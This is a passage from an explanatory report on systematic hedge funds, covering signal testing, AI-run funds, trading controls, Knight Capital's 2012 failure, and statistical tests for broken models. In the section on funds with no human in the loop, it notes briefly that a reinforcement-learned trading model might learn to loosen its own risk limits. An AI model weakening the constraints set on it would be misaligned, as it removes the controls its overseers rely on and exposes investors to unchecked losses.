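| 5% test, but researchers may reverse a failed signal | 98 | 16 | 14% |
| 1% test | 10 | 11 | 54% |
| 5% test, then another on fresh data | 2 | 13 | 84% |
| 5% test on 10,000 candidates, still with 20 real | 499 | 16 | 3% |

Man Numeric's ban on reversing signals helps a lot, because without it a worthless signal gets two chances to pass, one in each direction. The 1% test removes most of the worthless signals but also rejects five of the 16 real ones.

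A second test on fresh data works best, but fresh data are scarce. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 25 years of returns to have an 80% chance of passing a 5% test, so two such tests need about 50 years. By comparison, Man Group's finance chief told the conference covered by FIA that the firm's agents search 40 years of data. A signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs only about six years for each test.

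In the last row, AI produces ten times as many candidates but no additional real signals. That assumption is pessimistic, since Fang said AlphaGPT found ideas his team had missed in data they had already analysed. If the number of real signals also grew tenfold, to 200, the share would stay at 25%, but the reviewers would have to judge 650 signals instead of 65.

The "several dozen" approved signals are hard to interpret for the same reason. At a 5% threshold, about 36 of 720 worthless candidates would pass by luck. Man Numeric's thresholds are surely stricter than one 5% test, and its committee also considers the economic reasoning. But an outsider would need to know the number of candidates, including discarded variations, to estimate how many of the approved signals are real.

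### Positions nobody can explain

A reviewer with 65 candidates might reject every signal that nobody can explain. Martin Lueck, who helped build AHL and later co-founded the systematic firm Aspect Capital, favors a similar approach. Hedgeweek reported that he told the Financial Times he would not be comfortable putting capital into strategies whose sources of return are opaque. He left AHL in the 1990s, when Man Group owned it, partly because its models had become what he called "black box" systems.

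Lueck thinks language models can organise data, run analyses and help test ideas, but he opposes letting them replace people in forming hypotheses or letting an algorithm construct the portfolio. He worries about market stress, when a model's behaviour gets harder to interpret and people have to decide whether to trust it. Cliff Asness, founder of the quant firm AQR Capital Management, has described the industry as increasingly willing to "surrender" to machines.

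Much of the academic case for complex models comes from *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024). Bryan Kelly works at both AQR and Yale. Statisticians have long taught that a forecasting model should have as few parameters as possible, because a model with too many fits the noise in past data. The three economists proved, under their theory's assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In slides for an earlier talk, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) cited the language model GPT-3, which works well with 175 billion parameters.

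Their most complex example forecasts next month's return on the US stock market from 15 familiar variables, using 12,000 parameters and only 12 months of training data. The computer first creates 12,000 "features". Each one is a random weighted sum of the variables, passed through a sine or cosine curve. Ridge regression then chooses a coefficient for each feature by minimising

sum of squared forecast errors + z × sum of squared coefficients

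With 12 observations and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit the past data perfectly. The penalty z favours the one that spreads the fit across many tiny coefficients, which keeps the forecasts from swinging wildly. As the economists added features, the investor's results in their backtests improved. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same procedure, finds that the benefit runs out at about 50 features per observation, or 600 in total.

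*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) offered a much simpler explanation for the profits. The model's forecast is in effect a weighted average of the 12 returns in its training data, with the most weight on the months whose variables most resemble today's. Those variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the latest ones. The model therefore buys after recent gains, which is momentum, and bets less when the variables are volatile. Nagel also applied the method to artificial data in which gains tended to be followed by losses. The method still produced the same momentum strategy, which performed badly. The original model had done well because momentum happened to work in that period, not because it had learned this from the data.

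*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) found that the forecast from the version with 12,000 features converges mechanically on the historical average return as the penalty grows. With that average as the benchmark, the model's apparent skill at timing the market disappeared.

These criticisms weaken the best-known example more than the general theory. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates how predictable a quantity would be if a model had unlimited data, and finds that for many financial variables the estimate rises sharply with the model's complexity. For stock market returns, the estimated predictability is 10 to 20 times what forecasters typically achieve. But slightly different sets of features gave very different estimates, and a fund can't trade on a pattern it lacks the data to learn.

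Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wall Street is too complex to be left to humans?*, sided with Kelly. Brown, a former AQR research head (not the Renaissance chief executive of the same surname), compared the dispute to one among gamblers who built roulette computers in the 1970s. Some used the physics of the ball and wheel. He and others used statistical patterns, including the flaws of each wheel, and predicted more accurately, but they needed hours of calibration before they could bet. Well-run casinos rearranged their wheels every night, which made the previous day's calibration useless. A complex trading model has the same weakness if markets change before it has learned enough, and nothing alerts its owner to the change.

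Lueck's rule has more merit than enthusiasts for complex models may think. Suppose a reviewer who insists on an explanation rejects 80% of the worthless signals and 25% of the real ones. Of the original 65, about 10 worthless and 12 real signals remain, which raises the share of real ones from 25% to about 55%. The reviewer also rejects four real signals that nobody could explain, and a firm like AQR might reasonably want to keep them.

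The benefit depends on worthless signals being harder to explain well than real ones. Language models could remove that difference because they can write a plausible economic story for almost any pattern. If AlphaGPT's rationales are equally persuasive for real and worthless signals, reading them doesn't improve the odds of approving a real one. Bond warned in October 2026 of "cognitive surrender", in which staff depend too much on AI output, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

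Nagel's experiment is more useful to a reviewer than a story because a model can fail it. A reviewer can feed any model artificial data with a known pattern and see whether the model finds it. At a trend-following firm like Man AHL, such a test could also show that an impressive new model mostly copies what the fund already trades.

### Funds with no human in the loop

Some new funds advertise that humans make no trading decisions. Y Combinator's profile of Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund founded in 2026, describes AI that researches and executes every trade "end-to-end, no human in the loop". The fund trains its model by reinforcement learning, rewarding decisions that make money and penalising those that don't. Its founder, Michael Royzen, who previously ran an AI search company, reasons that trading resembles mathematics or coding because every decision eventually proves right or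 wrong in the market. But profit doesn't reliably show whether a trade was sound, so the feedback is much noisier than it is for a proof.

The fund claims a live Sharpe ratio above 3 and shows full results only to qualified investors on request. It can't have traded for long. Over six months, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would show a ratio of 3 or more about one time in 12.

Standard Signal says it logs every decision so that people can audit it, and that its infrastructure enforces hard risk limits the model can't change. Keeping the limits outside the model is sensible, because a model that learns by making money might otherwise learn to loosen them. The log only helps people investigate a trade after it has happened. Royzen hasn't published the limits or described any review of a retrained model before it trades. Y Combinator lists the team size as one, which would leave nobody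 else at the firm to do such a review.

A fund whose model updates itself poses a different problem for reviewers, because the model that trades in December may differ a lot from the one they examined in January. XAI Asset Management's system revises the relationships it trades on as new data arrive, and people rarely tune it, according to Matt in *How this AI hedge fund updates itself*. Reviewers can approve the learning procedure and limits on how far the positions may move. At Lumenai, which planned to launch a share fund around 1 June 2026, AI agents are meant to generate, evaluate and manage ideas continuously. Hedgeweek reported before the launch that the fund had no track record.

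Funds may also buy signals from outside companies that have automated the research. KelAI, a New York start-up, raised $5 million to run the whole research process autonomously and already has signals live with an institutional investor, according to AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026). A buyer should ask how many candidate signals the company tested, because it sells only those that passed its tests.

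In June 2024, the staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no baseline standard for AI use across finance. In March 2026, the CFTC launched an Innovation Task Force that covers AI and autonomous systems, according to the McCombs School of Business.

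## Watching live trading and stopping it when something fails

Once a model is trading, the people who watch it spend most of their time looking for faults in data, records and software, and rarely ask whether a particular trade was a good idea. They can stop the system if they find a serious fault, but automatic controls can often stop it sooner.

Even Renaissance, whose rule is not to interfere with the model, needs people to oversee live trading. Peter Brown told Goldman Sachs that when the firm sent its staff home during the Covid pandemic, it left a skeleton crew at its Long Island office to keep the computer running and operate the trading desk.

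### A day of checks

Man AHL's job advertisement for a *Front Office Analyst* describes a team that cleans the data feeds and trade signals, monitors the trading systems and fixes urgent problems during the day. The team also routinely manages risk parameters, which can change the fund's positions. According to the firm's advertisement for a *Quantitative Risk Manager*, its risk managers divide their time about equally between monitoring, research and building tools. These advertisements are evidence of what work the firm wants done, but not of how staff behave when something breaks.

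The day starts with checking the data. Missing prices are easy to spot, but a frozen price can do more harm because nothing looks wrong. If the hypothetical fund with 20 gold contracts estimates volatility from the last 20 trading days, nine days of a frozen gold price would lower the estimate from 16% to about 12%. The fund's sizing formula takes bigger positions when volatility is lower, so with the same forecast, the target would rise from 20 contracts to 27. Staff could catch this on the first day with an alert for any price that hasn't moved while another supplier's price for the same market has.

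Next, staff reconcile positions, which means comparing the fund's records with its broker's. Suppose the broker has bought the last four contracts but the message confirming the purchase got lost. The fund holds 20, its records show 16, and the software orders four more. If the software recalculates every minute and every confirmation goes missing, an hour later it has bought another 240 contracts, worth $120 million, which is more than the fund's entire capital. Renaissance has automated some of this kind of checking. Brown said the firm replicated its counterparties' margin calculations, so it can verify the deposits they demand.

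Comparing two sets of orders is as useful after a model goes live as it is before. Staff can rerun the model on the day's data, and if its orders differ from those the broker received, the cause may be a software fault or an override that somebody forgot to record.

Staff also watch what the trades cost. *Quant hedge fund of the year*, a profile of Man AHL for Risk.net's 2018 awards, describes a floor-to-ceiling screen in the London office that shows the stream of trades and how the firm is executing them. An order can go to Man AHL's own execution algorithms, to a dealer's algorithm or to the firm's human traders. A machine-learning algorithm chooses between them using Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. It estimates the probability that each route is the best and divides the orders in those proportions, so human traders with a 10% chance of being the best route get about 10% of the orders.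 It then updates its estimates from the results. If every route became more expensive at once, the algorithm would still choose the least bad one, so someone has to monitor the total cost of trading.

A fund can exceed a position limit without trading. Man AHL limits its positions relative to each market's average daily trading volume. With a limit of 5%, a fund could hold 50 contracts in a market that trades 1,000 a day. If average volume falls to 600, the limit drops to 30, and the fund holds 20 contracts too many in a market where selling has become harder.

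An analyst can usually correct a bad price alone, but bigger problems go to someone with the authority to reduce or stop trading. During Renaissance's losses in March 2000, the head of production interrupted a meeting to tell Brown about the third bad day.

### Why staff check exceptions and totals

If a fund sends one order a day in each of 700 markets, about as many as Man AHL trades, a reviewer would need more than 23 hours to spend two minutes on each order. The reviewer would also learn very little, as Simons's wheat comparison implies. Matthew Sargaison, then Man AHL's co-chief executive, said in *Quant hedge fund of the year* that momentum is "a relatively weak signal at a single market level". If following trends in one market has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, the position makes money on about 50.8% of days. A reviewer who cancelled every order that looked foolish would make the fund discretionary.

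Staff can instead define what a normal order looks like and read only the exceptions. If the definition covers 99.9% of healthy orders, 700 orders a day produce about two false alarms every three days, which leaves time to investigate each one.

Errors too small to see in any single order can show up in the average over many orders. Suppose a change at a broker adds 0.02% to the cost of every trade. Prices typically move by about 0.5% either way between the model's decision and the purchase, which hides the extra cost in any one trade. Over 10,000 trades, or about three weeks at 700 trades a day, those moves mostly cancel out. The uncertainty in the average falls to only 0.005% (0.5% ÷ √10,000), so the extra 0.02% becomes obvious.

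Man AHL's risk chief has compared monitoring machine-learning algorithms to monitoring human portfolio managers, since risk staff have to get to know both, according to *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief*. Risk managers don't approve a human manager's every trade either, but they notice when someone who normally takes small positions takes a huge one. Before its first machine-learning model traded client money, Man AHL built diagnostic tools to learn how the model behaved in different scenarios, which can help staff recognise unusual behaviour later.

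The comparison is less useful for faulty software. Unlike a human manager, the software can't answer questions, and it can send a million orders before anyone has time to question them.

### Limits, kill switches and restarts

The fastest controls are automatic limits on the size and price of each order, applied before the order leaves the firm. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who may send the order anyway. A hard block stops the order, and traders should not be able to get round it by changing the limit or splitting the order.

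The hypothetical fund might set a soft block at 30 gold contracts and a hard block at 50, and refuse any price more than 3% from the last trade. These limits would stop a mistaken order for 400 contracts, but not the fault with the lost confirmations, because each of those orders was for only four. To catch that fault, the fund has to add up the small orders and compare the total with the purchase the model originally specified. ESMA expects firms to do this to guard against software loops.

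A loss limit shuts down a strategy after it has lost a set amount. Choosing the amount is difficult because working models lose money too. If a $100 million fund has volatility of 10% a year, a daily loss limit of 1% would halt a working model about 14 times a year. A 3% limit would seldom interrupt it, but a software fault could cost $3 million before the limit took effect. Position limits usually catch a fault sooner, since an unwanted position has to build up before it can lose much. A loss limit is also triggered by both faulty software and a bad market, and the case for selling is much less clear in a bad market.

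A kill switch cancels open orders and blocks new ones, but the fund keeps whatever it already holds. If someone uses the switch after a gold purchase has gone through but before the silver sale that hedges it, the fund is left with unhedged gold. Staff need a plan for positions like this and a way to trade them while the system is off, such as phoning a broker.

Before a restart, staff have to confirm that the fault is gone, that the fund's records match the broker's, and that the software will calculate new orders from current prices rather than resend old ones. A cautious firm would restart with a very low limit on order size and raise it as the checks pass.

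### What the law requires, and of whom

The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supplements MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets. The US equivalent, often called the market access rule, is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011). It is much shorter and leaves brokers to design most of the controls.

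| | European Commission regulation | Code of Federal Regulations rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access to a market | Brokers and dealers with access to securities markets, or that give customers access |
| Limits on orders | Price, value, volume and number of messages; a cap on repeated executions | Credit or capital limits; price and size; duplicate orders |
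| Monitoring | The trader and independent risk staff watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Surveillance staff get immediate reports of completed trades |
| Stopping | The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders, and has a plan for shutting down | No kill switch specified |
| Restarting | After too many repeated executions, the system stays off until a designated person re-enables it | No procedure specified |
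| Yearly duties | Self-assessment, and tests at twice the recent peak volume | Review, and certification by the chief executive |

A hedge fund that trades through a broker usually has few direct duties under either set of rules. The US rule applies to brokers and dealers, including those that let customers send orders straight to an exchange, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker must have exclusive control of the financial limits, so it can't let a fund run them. The rule covers only securities, so it wouldn't apply to the gold futures. In the EU, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible if a client with direct access isn't an investment firm subject to MiFID II.

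Brokers set these limits largely to protect themselves. A broker that allows the hypothetical fund $300 million of positions has no reason to block a mistaken order that doubles the fund's gold position from $10 million to $20 million. A fund that wants to catch such mistakes needs tighter limits of its own.

The European Commission's regulation allows a firm to override a limit that has blocked an order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. The procedure applies to safety limits rather than a model's forecasts, but it is more specific about who decides than the funds' published override policies.

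ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer chose the price, size or timing, so a firm can't avoid the EU rules by having a person approve each order. ESMA wrote its non-binding briefing after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets prompted a review of firms' controls in 2024. The review found that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that their practices were "not always robust". ESMA also wants firms to consider AI-generated trading signals when they set limits, because other software often turns those signals into orders without human intervention.

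Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked whether ten firms that trade with their own money met the same technical standards. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate limits on orders before they reached the market. Most weaknesses were in how people managed the controls. Some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for the limits or who could operate each algorithm, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. The regulator used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm) to make sure that two firms improved, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

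### Renaissance in the flash crash

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, Renaissance stopped trading because its staff saw absurd prices and long delays in the price feeds. Delayed prices can lose a fund money even if its model works perfectly. Suppose a share has fallen to $36 and recovered to $40, but the fund's feed still shows $36. The fund may offer to sell the share for $36. Traders with faster data will accept that offer immediately and ignore any outdated offer that would favour the fund.

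Sitting out was an override, assuming the model would otherwise have sent orders, but staff only had to recognise that the model's inputs were unreliable, not disagree with a forecast. Brown didn't tell Goldman Sachs who made the decision, how long the pause lasted or what happened to orders already in the market. The main lesson he drew was that exchanges needed more capacity for sudden surges in volume, which they have since added.

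### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital let faulty software trade for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight was a broker, not a fund, and accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

| Date or time | What happened |
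|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a feature called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the function that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the feature |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages; a technician misses one of eight servers, and nobody double-checks |
| 1 August, from 8:01 am | An internal system sends staff 97 emails before the market opens, citing the error "Power Peg disabled" |
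| 9:30 am | The market opens |
| Over about 45 minutes | Knight makes 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders |

The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. The setting started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, whose check for whether it had bought or sold enough no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information didn't reach the software sending them. The hypothetical gold fund had the same problem when its confirmations went missing.

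Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read. The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second.

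Senior staff at Knight saw positions building up at the open, but their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones came from. Knight had automatic loss limits for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but no procedure for halting the order software when it malfunctioned.

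Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the firm removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Renaissance's staff stopped trading without first finding out why the feeds were late. Knight's staff tried to find the cause of their problem first, and the firm eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. Their choice was harder in one respect, because disconnecting the system would have left customers' orders unfilled. But the SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. ESMA now advises that an IT department can't serve as the required second line of monitoring because it lacks the power to challenge traders independently.

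Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule. In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks accidentally kept using data from a weekend test when trading began on Monday. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its others could also send mistaken orders.

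## Telling a broken model from an unlucky one

Once staff have ruled out bad data and faulty software, a losing model is either unlucky or broken, and both kinds can produce the same losses for years. An unlucky model still forecasts prices slightly better than chance but has had a run of bad results. A broken one trades on a pattern that has disappeared, perhaps because other funds found it or the market changed.

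A sound model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 does worse than cash in about one year in six, while a worthless model does so in one year in two. A losing year is therefore only weak evidence against a model.

### How many years a test needs

Suppose staff measure a model's Sharpe ratio over T years and call the model broken if the result falls below some alarm level. The measured ratio differs from the true one by luck, with a standard error of about 1/√T. If a sound model's true ratio is S, the alarm level has to meet two conditions:

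- A sound model sets off a false alarm only 5% of the time: alarm level = S − 1.645/√T
- A worthless model, whose true ratio is zero, sets off the alarm 80% of the time: alarm level = 0.842/√T

Setting the two equal gives S = 2.487/√T, and therefore

T = 2.487² ÷ S² ≈ 6.2 ÷ S² years

Telling a broken model from an unlucky one takes 25 years for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, six years for 1 and a year and a half for 2. The first two figures also apply to testing a new signal. Collecting daily returns instead of monthly ones doesn't shorten the wait, because a fund's average return depends only on its starting value, its final value and the time between them.

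The firm doesn't know S exactly either. CFM, a systematic firm in Paris, cites a formula by the economist Andrew Lo that puts the standard error at √((1 + S²/2)/T). *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) applies it to a measured ratio of 1 over three years and gets 0.71, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. With daily data the error is lower, closer to 0.58, but a model that looks good after three years may still be mediocre.

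The 6.2/S² rule also assumes that a broken model was worthless from the first day of the test. If a model works for ten years and then breaks, its good years hide the bad ones in the average. Drawdown limits and running-sum tests reduce this problem by giving little or no weight to old profits.

### Drawdown limits

Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, all of CFM, calculated how bad a drawdown has to be before it casts doubt on a model. A firm could apply their test as follows:

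1. Before trading starts, write down the Sharpe ratio the model should achieve before costs, and its yearly volatility.
2. Measure the current drawdown before costs and divide it by the volatility. If volatility is 10%, a 12% fall has a depth of 1.2.
3. Compare the depth with 1.5/S, and the time since the last peak with 2.14/S² years. At any one moment, a sound model has a 5% chance of being beyond each limit.
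4. If the drawdown is beyond a limit, either accept it as bad luck or lower the assumed ratio until the drawdown no longer looks extreme. A fall of 20% has a depth of 2, so a manager who had assumed a ratio of 1 would lower it to 0.75.

The depth limit comes from the chance that a sound model is more than d below its peak. Over a long record with normally distributed returns, that chance is e^(−2Sd), where S is the Sharpe ratio, and it equals 5% when d is 1.5/S. The limits are loose for weak models. After ten years, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown that has already lasted at least seven years.

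The 5% applies to a single check, but staff check every day. A sound model takes an average of (e^(2Sd) − 2Sd − 1)/(2S²) years to first fall d times its yearly volatility below a peak, where S is its Sharpe ratio. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a limit of 1.5, that is about eight years. A worthless model takes an average of d² years, or two and a quarter at the same limit. In Landolfi's simulations, half of all sound models with a Sharpe ratio of 1 fell at least 1.37 times their yearly volatility from a peak within five years, and one in ten fell at least 2.16 times. A limit of 1.5 would wrongly stop roughly four in ten of them in that time.

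One remedy is to allow a deeper drawdown as the track record gets longer. In *Drawdowns* (2020), Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, several of whom worked at Man Group, found that drawdown rules can help detect managers who have lost their edge. In their simulations, which LeCompte summarises in *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric*, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and volatility of 10% has a 43% chance of falling 20% at some point in ten years and a 9.9% chance of falling 30%. The 43% rose to 55% when the simulations used actual US stock returns, which have more extreme months and both calm and volatile periods. One rule they tested halves the allocation when the drawdown reaches a threshold and restores it after the strategy has recovered half the loss. This generally lowers the firm's expected return unless it takes more risk elsewhere in the meantime.

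In *The Pros and Cons of Drawdown as a Statistical Measure of Risk*, Harding, writing at the systematic firm Winton, objected to relying on maximum drawdown at all because it is a single "highly error-prone statistic". An average of the ten worst five-day losses would be less error-prone. He also pointed out that drawdowns look deeper when measured more often, so a limit based on monthly returns will stop too many sound models if staff check it daily.

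Firms also have to decide how long to wait for a recovery. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, found that under textbook assumptions the wait is three times as long as the fall. To see why, measure profit in units of yearly volatility. After t years, a sound model has a 5% chance of having made less than

S × t − 1.645 × √t

This line falls at first because √t grows faster than t when t is small. It reaches its lowest point after (1.645/2S)² years and returns to zero after four times as long. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, it bottoms out after eight months, at a loss of about 0.7 times yearly volatility, and takes another 24 months to recover. A higher Sharpe ratio shortens both periods, but the recovery still takes three times as long as the fall.

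The line joins the bad outcomes at each date rather than following one fund, so an actual drawdown can end much sooner or later. The textbook assumptions also ignore serial correlation, the tendency of one month's return to resemble the last. According to Bailey and López de Prado, this can understate a hedge fund strategy's potential loss by as much as 70%. They estimate that some firms may be firing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend. At that ratio, a firm that meant to stop 5% of its sound models could be stopping more than 15%. CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, reported that with the serial correlation found in hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013, recovery could take as little as 1.6 times as long as the fall.

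The right limit also depends on the trading style. In Landolfi's simulations, the one-in-ten drawdown was about a third deeper for strategies that earn small steady gains and suffer rare large losses. Trend-following strategies fell about as far as the textbook model predicts but took about 8% longer to recover. Uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio made the one-in-ten loss of starting capital 48% larger, a bigger effect than any trading style had.

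### A running-sum test

Factories use a running-sum test, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. Thomas Philips, Emmanuel Yashchin and David Stein adapted it in 2003 for investors who monitor outside managers. Uthaisaad, in *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Management*, documents a software version. Each month it divides the fund's return above its benchmark by the usual monthly volatility, which gives a score x, and then updates a running sum:

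new sum = max(0, old sum − x + k)

Losses raise the sum and gains lower it, but never below zero, so a long run of good years can't offset later losses. The allowance k is halfway between the average monthly scores of a good fund and a bad one. Here a good fund has a yearly ratio of 0.5 and a bad one has a ratio of zero, so k is 0.25/√12, or about 0.07.

Suppose the sum is 2 and monthly volatility is 3%. The fund loses 1.5%, a score of −0.5, and the sum rises to 2.57. Next month it gains 3%, a score of 1, and the sum drops to 1.64. If the sum passes 6.66, the software raises an alarm and starts again.

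At an alarm level of 6.66, a good fund sets off a false alarm every 84 months on average, and the test catches a fund that has gone bad after 41 months. Uthaisaad compares those 41 months with the 16 years a conventional test would need. Part of the gain in speed comes from tolerating many more false alarms than the conventional test does. Raising the alarm level to 10 would make false alarms about two and a half times rarer, but the test would take about 1.8 times as long to catch a broken model.

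With a false alarm every seven years, the delay depends heavily on how good the model was before it broke:

| Sharpe ratio while sound | Single test, 5% false alarms and 80% power | Average delay of running-sum test | 5% drawdown limit at 10% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 years | 3.4 years | 30% |
| 1 | 6 years | 2 years | 15% |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 1 year | 7.5% |

If the allowance is zero, the running sum is the drawdown divided by volatility. Using an allowance improves the test slightly. For a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and an alarm level that gives one false alarm every eight years, it brings detection forward by about a month. A firm's choice of alarm level matters far more than its choice between these two tests.

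### What an alarm means

Suppose 5% of a firm's models break each year. Its alarm catches 60% of the broken ones but also goes off for 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

- Broken models that set off the alarm: 50 × 0.60 = 30
- Sound models that set off the alarm: 950 × 0.10 = 95
- Chance that a model with an alarm is broken: 30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 24%

About three quarters of the alarms are false because sound models outnumber broken ones by 19 to one. A low base rate is also why most signals with good backtests can be worthless. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 20 of the 875 models without one are broken, or 2.3%.

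A firm that stopped a model at every alarm would lose a lot of profit. If a sound model earns 10% a year above cash and a broken one loses 3% to trading costs, a model with a 24% chance of being broken still has an expected return of 6.9% above cash. The expected return is lower if a broken model can lose much more than its trading costs. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, and perhaps to cut the position in the meantime. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a running-sum test used in this way, to direct investors' attention to possible problems, along with a comparison with similar managers.

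A second piece of evidence can change the odds considerably. Suppose investigators find a fault that appears in half of broken models but only a tenth of sound ones. Of the 125 models with an alarm, 15 broken ones and about ten sound ones would have the fault, so finding it raises the chance that a model is broken from 24% to 61%. This works only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. A drawdown limit adds little to a running-sum alarm, because the same losses set off both.

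### Evidence besides the losses

Rerunning the model on each day's data helps staff interpret losses as well as catch faulty orders. Suppose the fund lost 4% in six months while the simulated trades from these reruns gained 2%. Luck in the market affected both equally, so it can't explain the gap. The cause must be costs, execution, software or an override. If the simulated trades also lost 4%, the trading was fine and the forecasts were wrong, either through bad luck or because the pattern they relied on has disappeared. Fin24 (2016) reports that scientists at Renaissance checked that trades and profits matched what the system was supposed to produce, because a bad price or other glitch could disrupt the whole operation.

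Comparing live results with the original backtest also helps. A model that has fallen short of its backtest since the first day of live trading probably passed its tests by luck and never worked. If live results matched the backtest for years and then stopped, it is more likely that the market changed.

Costs provide evidence much faster than returns do, because staff can measure a small rise in costs within weeks. If profits before costs are steady but the fund is losing money, the forecasts still work and the fund may have grown too large. This is one reason Rej and colleagues monitor results before costs.

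Crowding, in which many funds hold the same positions, can make a model lose money in two ways. Competitors may gradually trade away the pattern the model relies on, and the model then stays broken. Or they may all sell at once, which causes sudden losses even if the model's forecasts are still good. Staff can look for crowding by checking whether similar funds lose money on the same days and whether rivals also hold the fund's worst-performing positions. Teitelbaum reported that four of Renaissance's ten largest shareholdings in June 2007 were also among AQR's top ten.

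It also helps to know how many signals are failing. If a fund combines 20 independent signals, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, about six of them will do worse than cash in a typical year, so one losing signal is little cause for concern. If 18 lose in the same year, bad luck is practically ruled out, and the losses must share a cause, such as a data fault, many investors selling at once or a dependence on the same market conditions. According to Fin24, Renaissance usually kept signals that had stopped working, because they sometimes started working again and removing them could have unintended consequences.

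### The 1989 dispute at Medallion

Medallion grew out of Axcom, a trading business that Simons set up for James Ax, a prize-winning number theorist. In the 1980s Ax and his researchers used models to trade futures. Sandor Straus, a former Medallion manager, told Teitelbaum that one of their rules was to bet against contracts that opened sharply above their previous close and buy those that opened sharply below it. In 1987 Ax overrode his models to buy Eurodollar futures, which gain when short-term dollar interest rates fall. The trade helped him avoid that year's crash and earn a double-digit return, according to Novel Investor's notes on Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*.

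Simons and Ax launched Medallion in March 1988, and it gained 8.8% that year. By April 1989 its losses from the peak had reached about 30%. Ax wanted to keep trading because he had accounted for a drawdown of that size in his models. Simons wanted to stop and find out what was going on. Both men talked to their lawyers, and Ax threatened to sue. Simons pulled rank, and Ax left. Trading stopped in June, according to Lux (2000), in *How does this prize-winning mathematician … rack up his astonishing returns?*

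Ax may well have been right that a sound model could lose 30%. By Landolfi's figures, a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a one-in-ten chance of falling at least 1.32 times its yearly volatility during its first year. If Medallion's volatility was 23% or more, a 30% fall was at least that likely. But the chance that a model is sound after losing 30% also depends on how often models break and how often broken ones lose that much. Ax based his allowance for drawdowns on models he assumed still worked, and whether they did was the point in dispute.

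The published figures are hard to reconcile. Medallion finished 1989 down only 4.1% after earlier gains, so $100 invested at the launch was worth about $104 at the end of that year. If $104 was 30% below the peak, the fund must have reached $149 and lost most of that gain within its first nine months. Otherwise it must have fallen much further and recovered later in 1989, although Lux wrote that it lost money steadily until the halt. The 30% may refer to only part of what Ax traded.

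The halt was an override, and a model change followed. Elwyn Berlekamp, a mathematician and former Axcom consultant, bought most of Ax's stake. Over six months he overhauled the trading system with Simons, Straus and Henry Laufer, another mathematician. Lux described the rebuild as a move away from fundamental analysis (trading on economic news and supply and demand), but according to Teitelbaum, Ax had already been using models. Other sources describe a move to shorter trades. The new system exploited small, short-term fluctuations that the team called "ghosts", according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Elwyn Berlekamp*. According to Novel Investor, Berlekamp had pushed for shorter trades because the longer-term ones had done worse, and the fund came to hold positions for between a day and a half and a week and a half on average. The system started in late 1989 with $27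 million.

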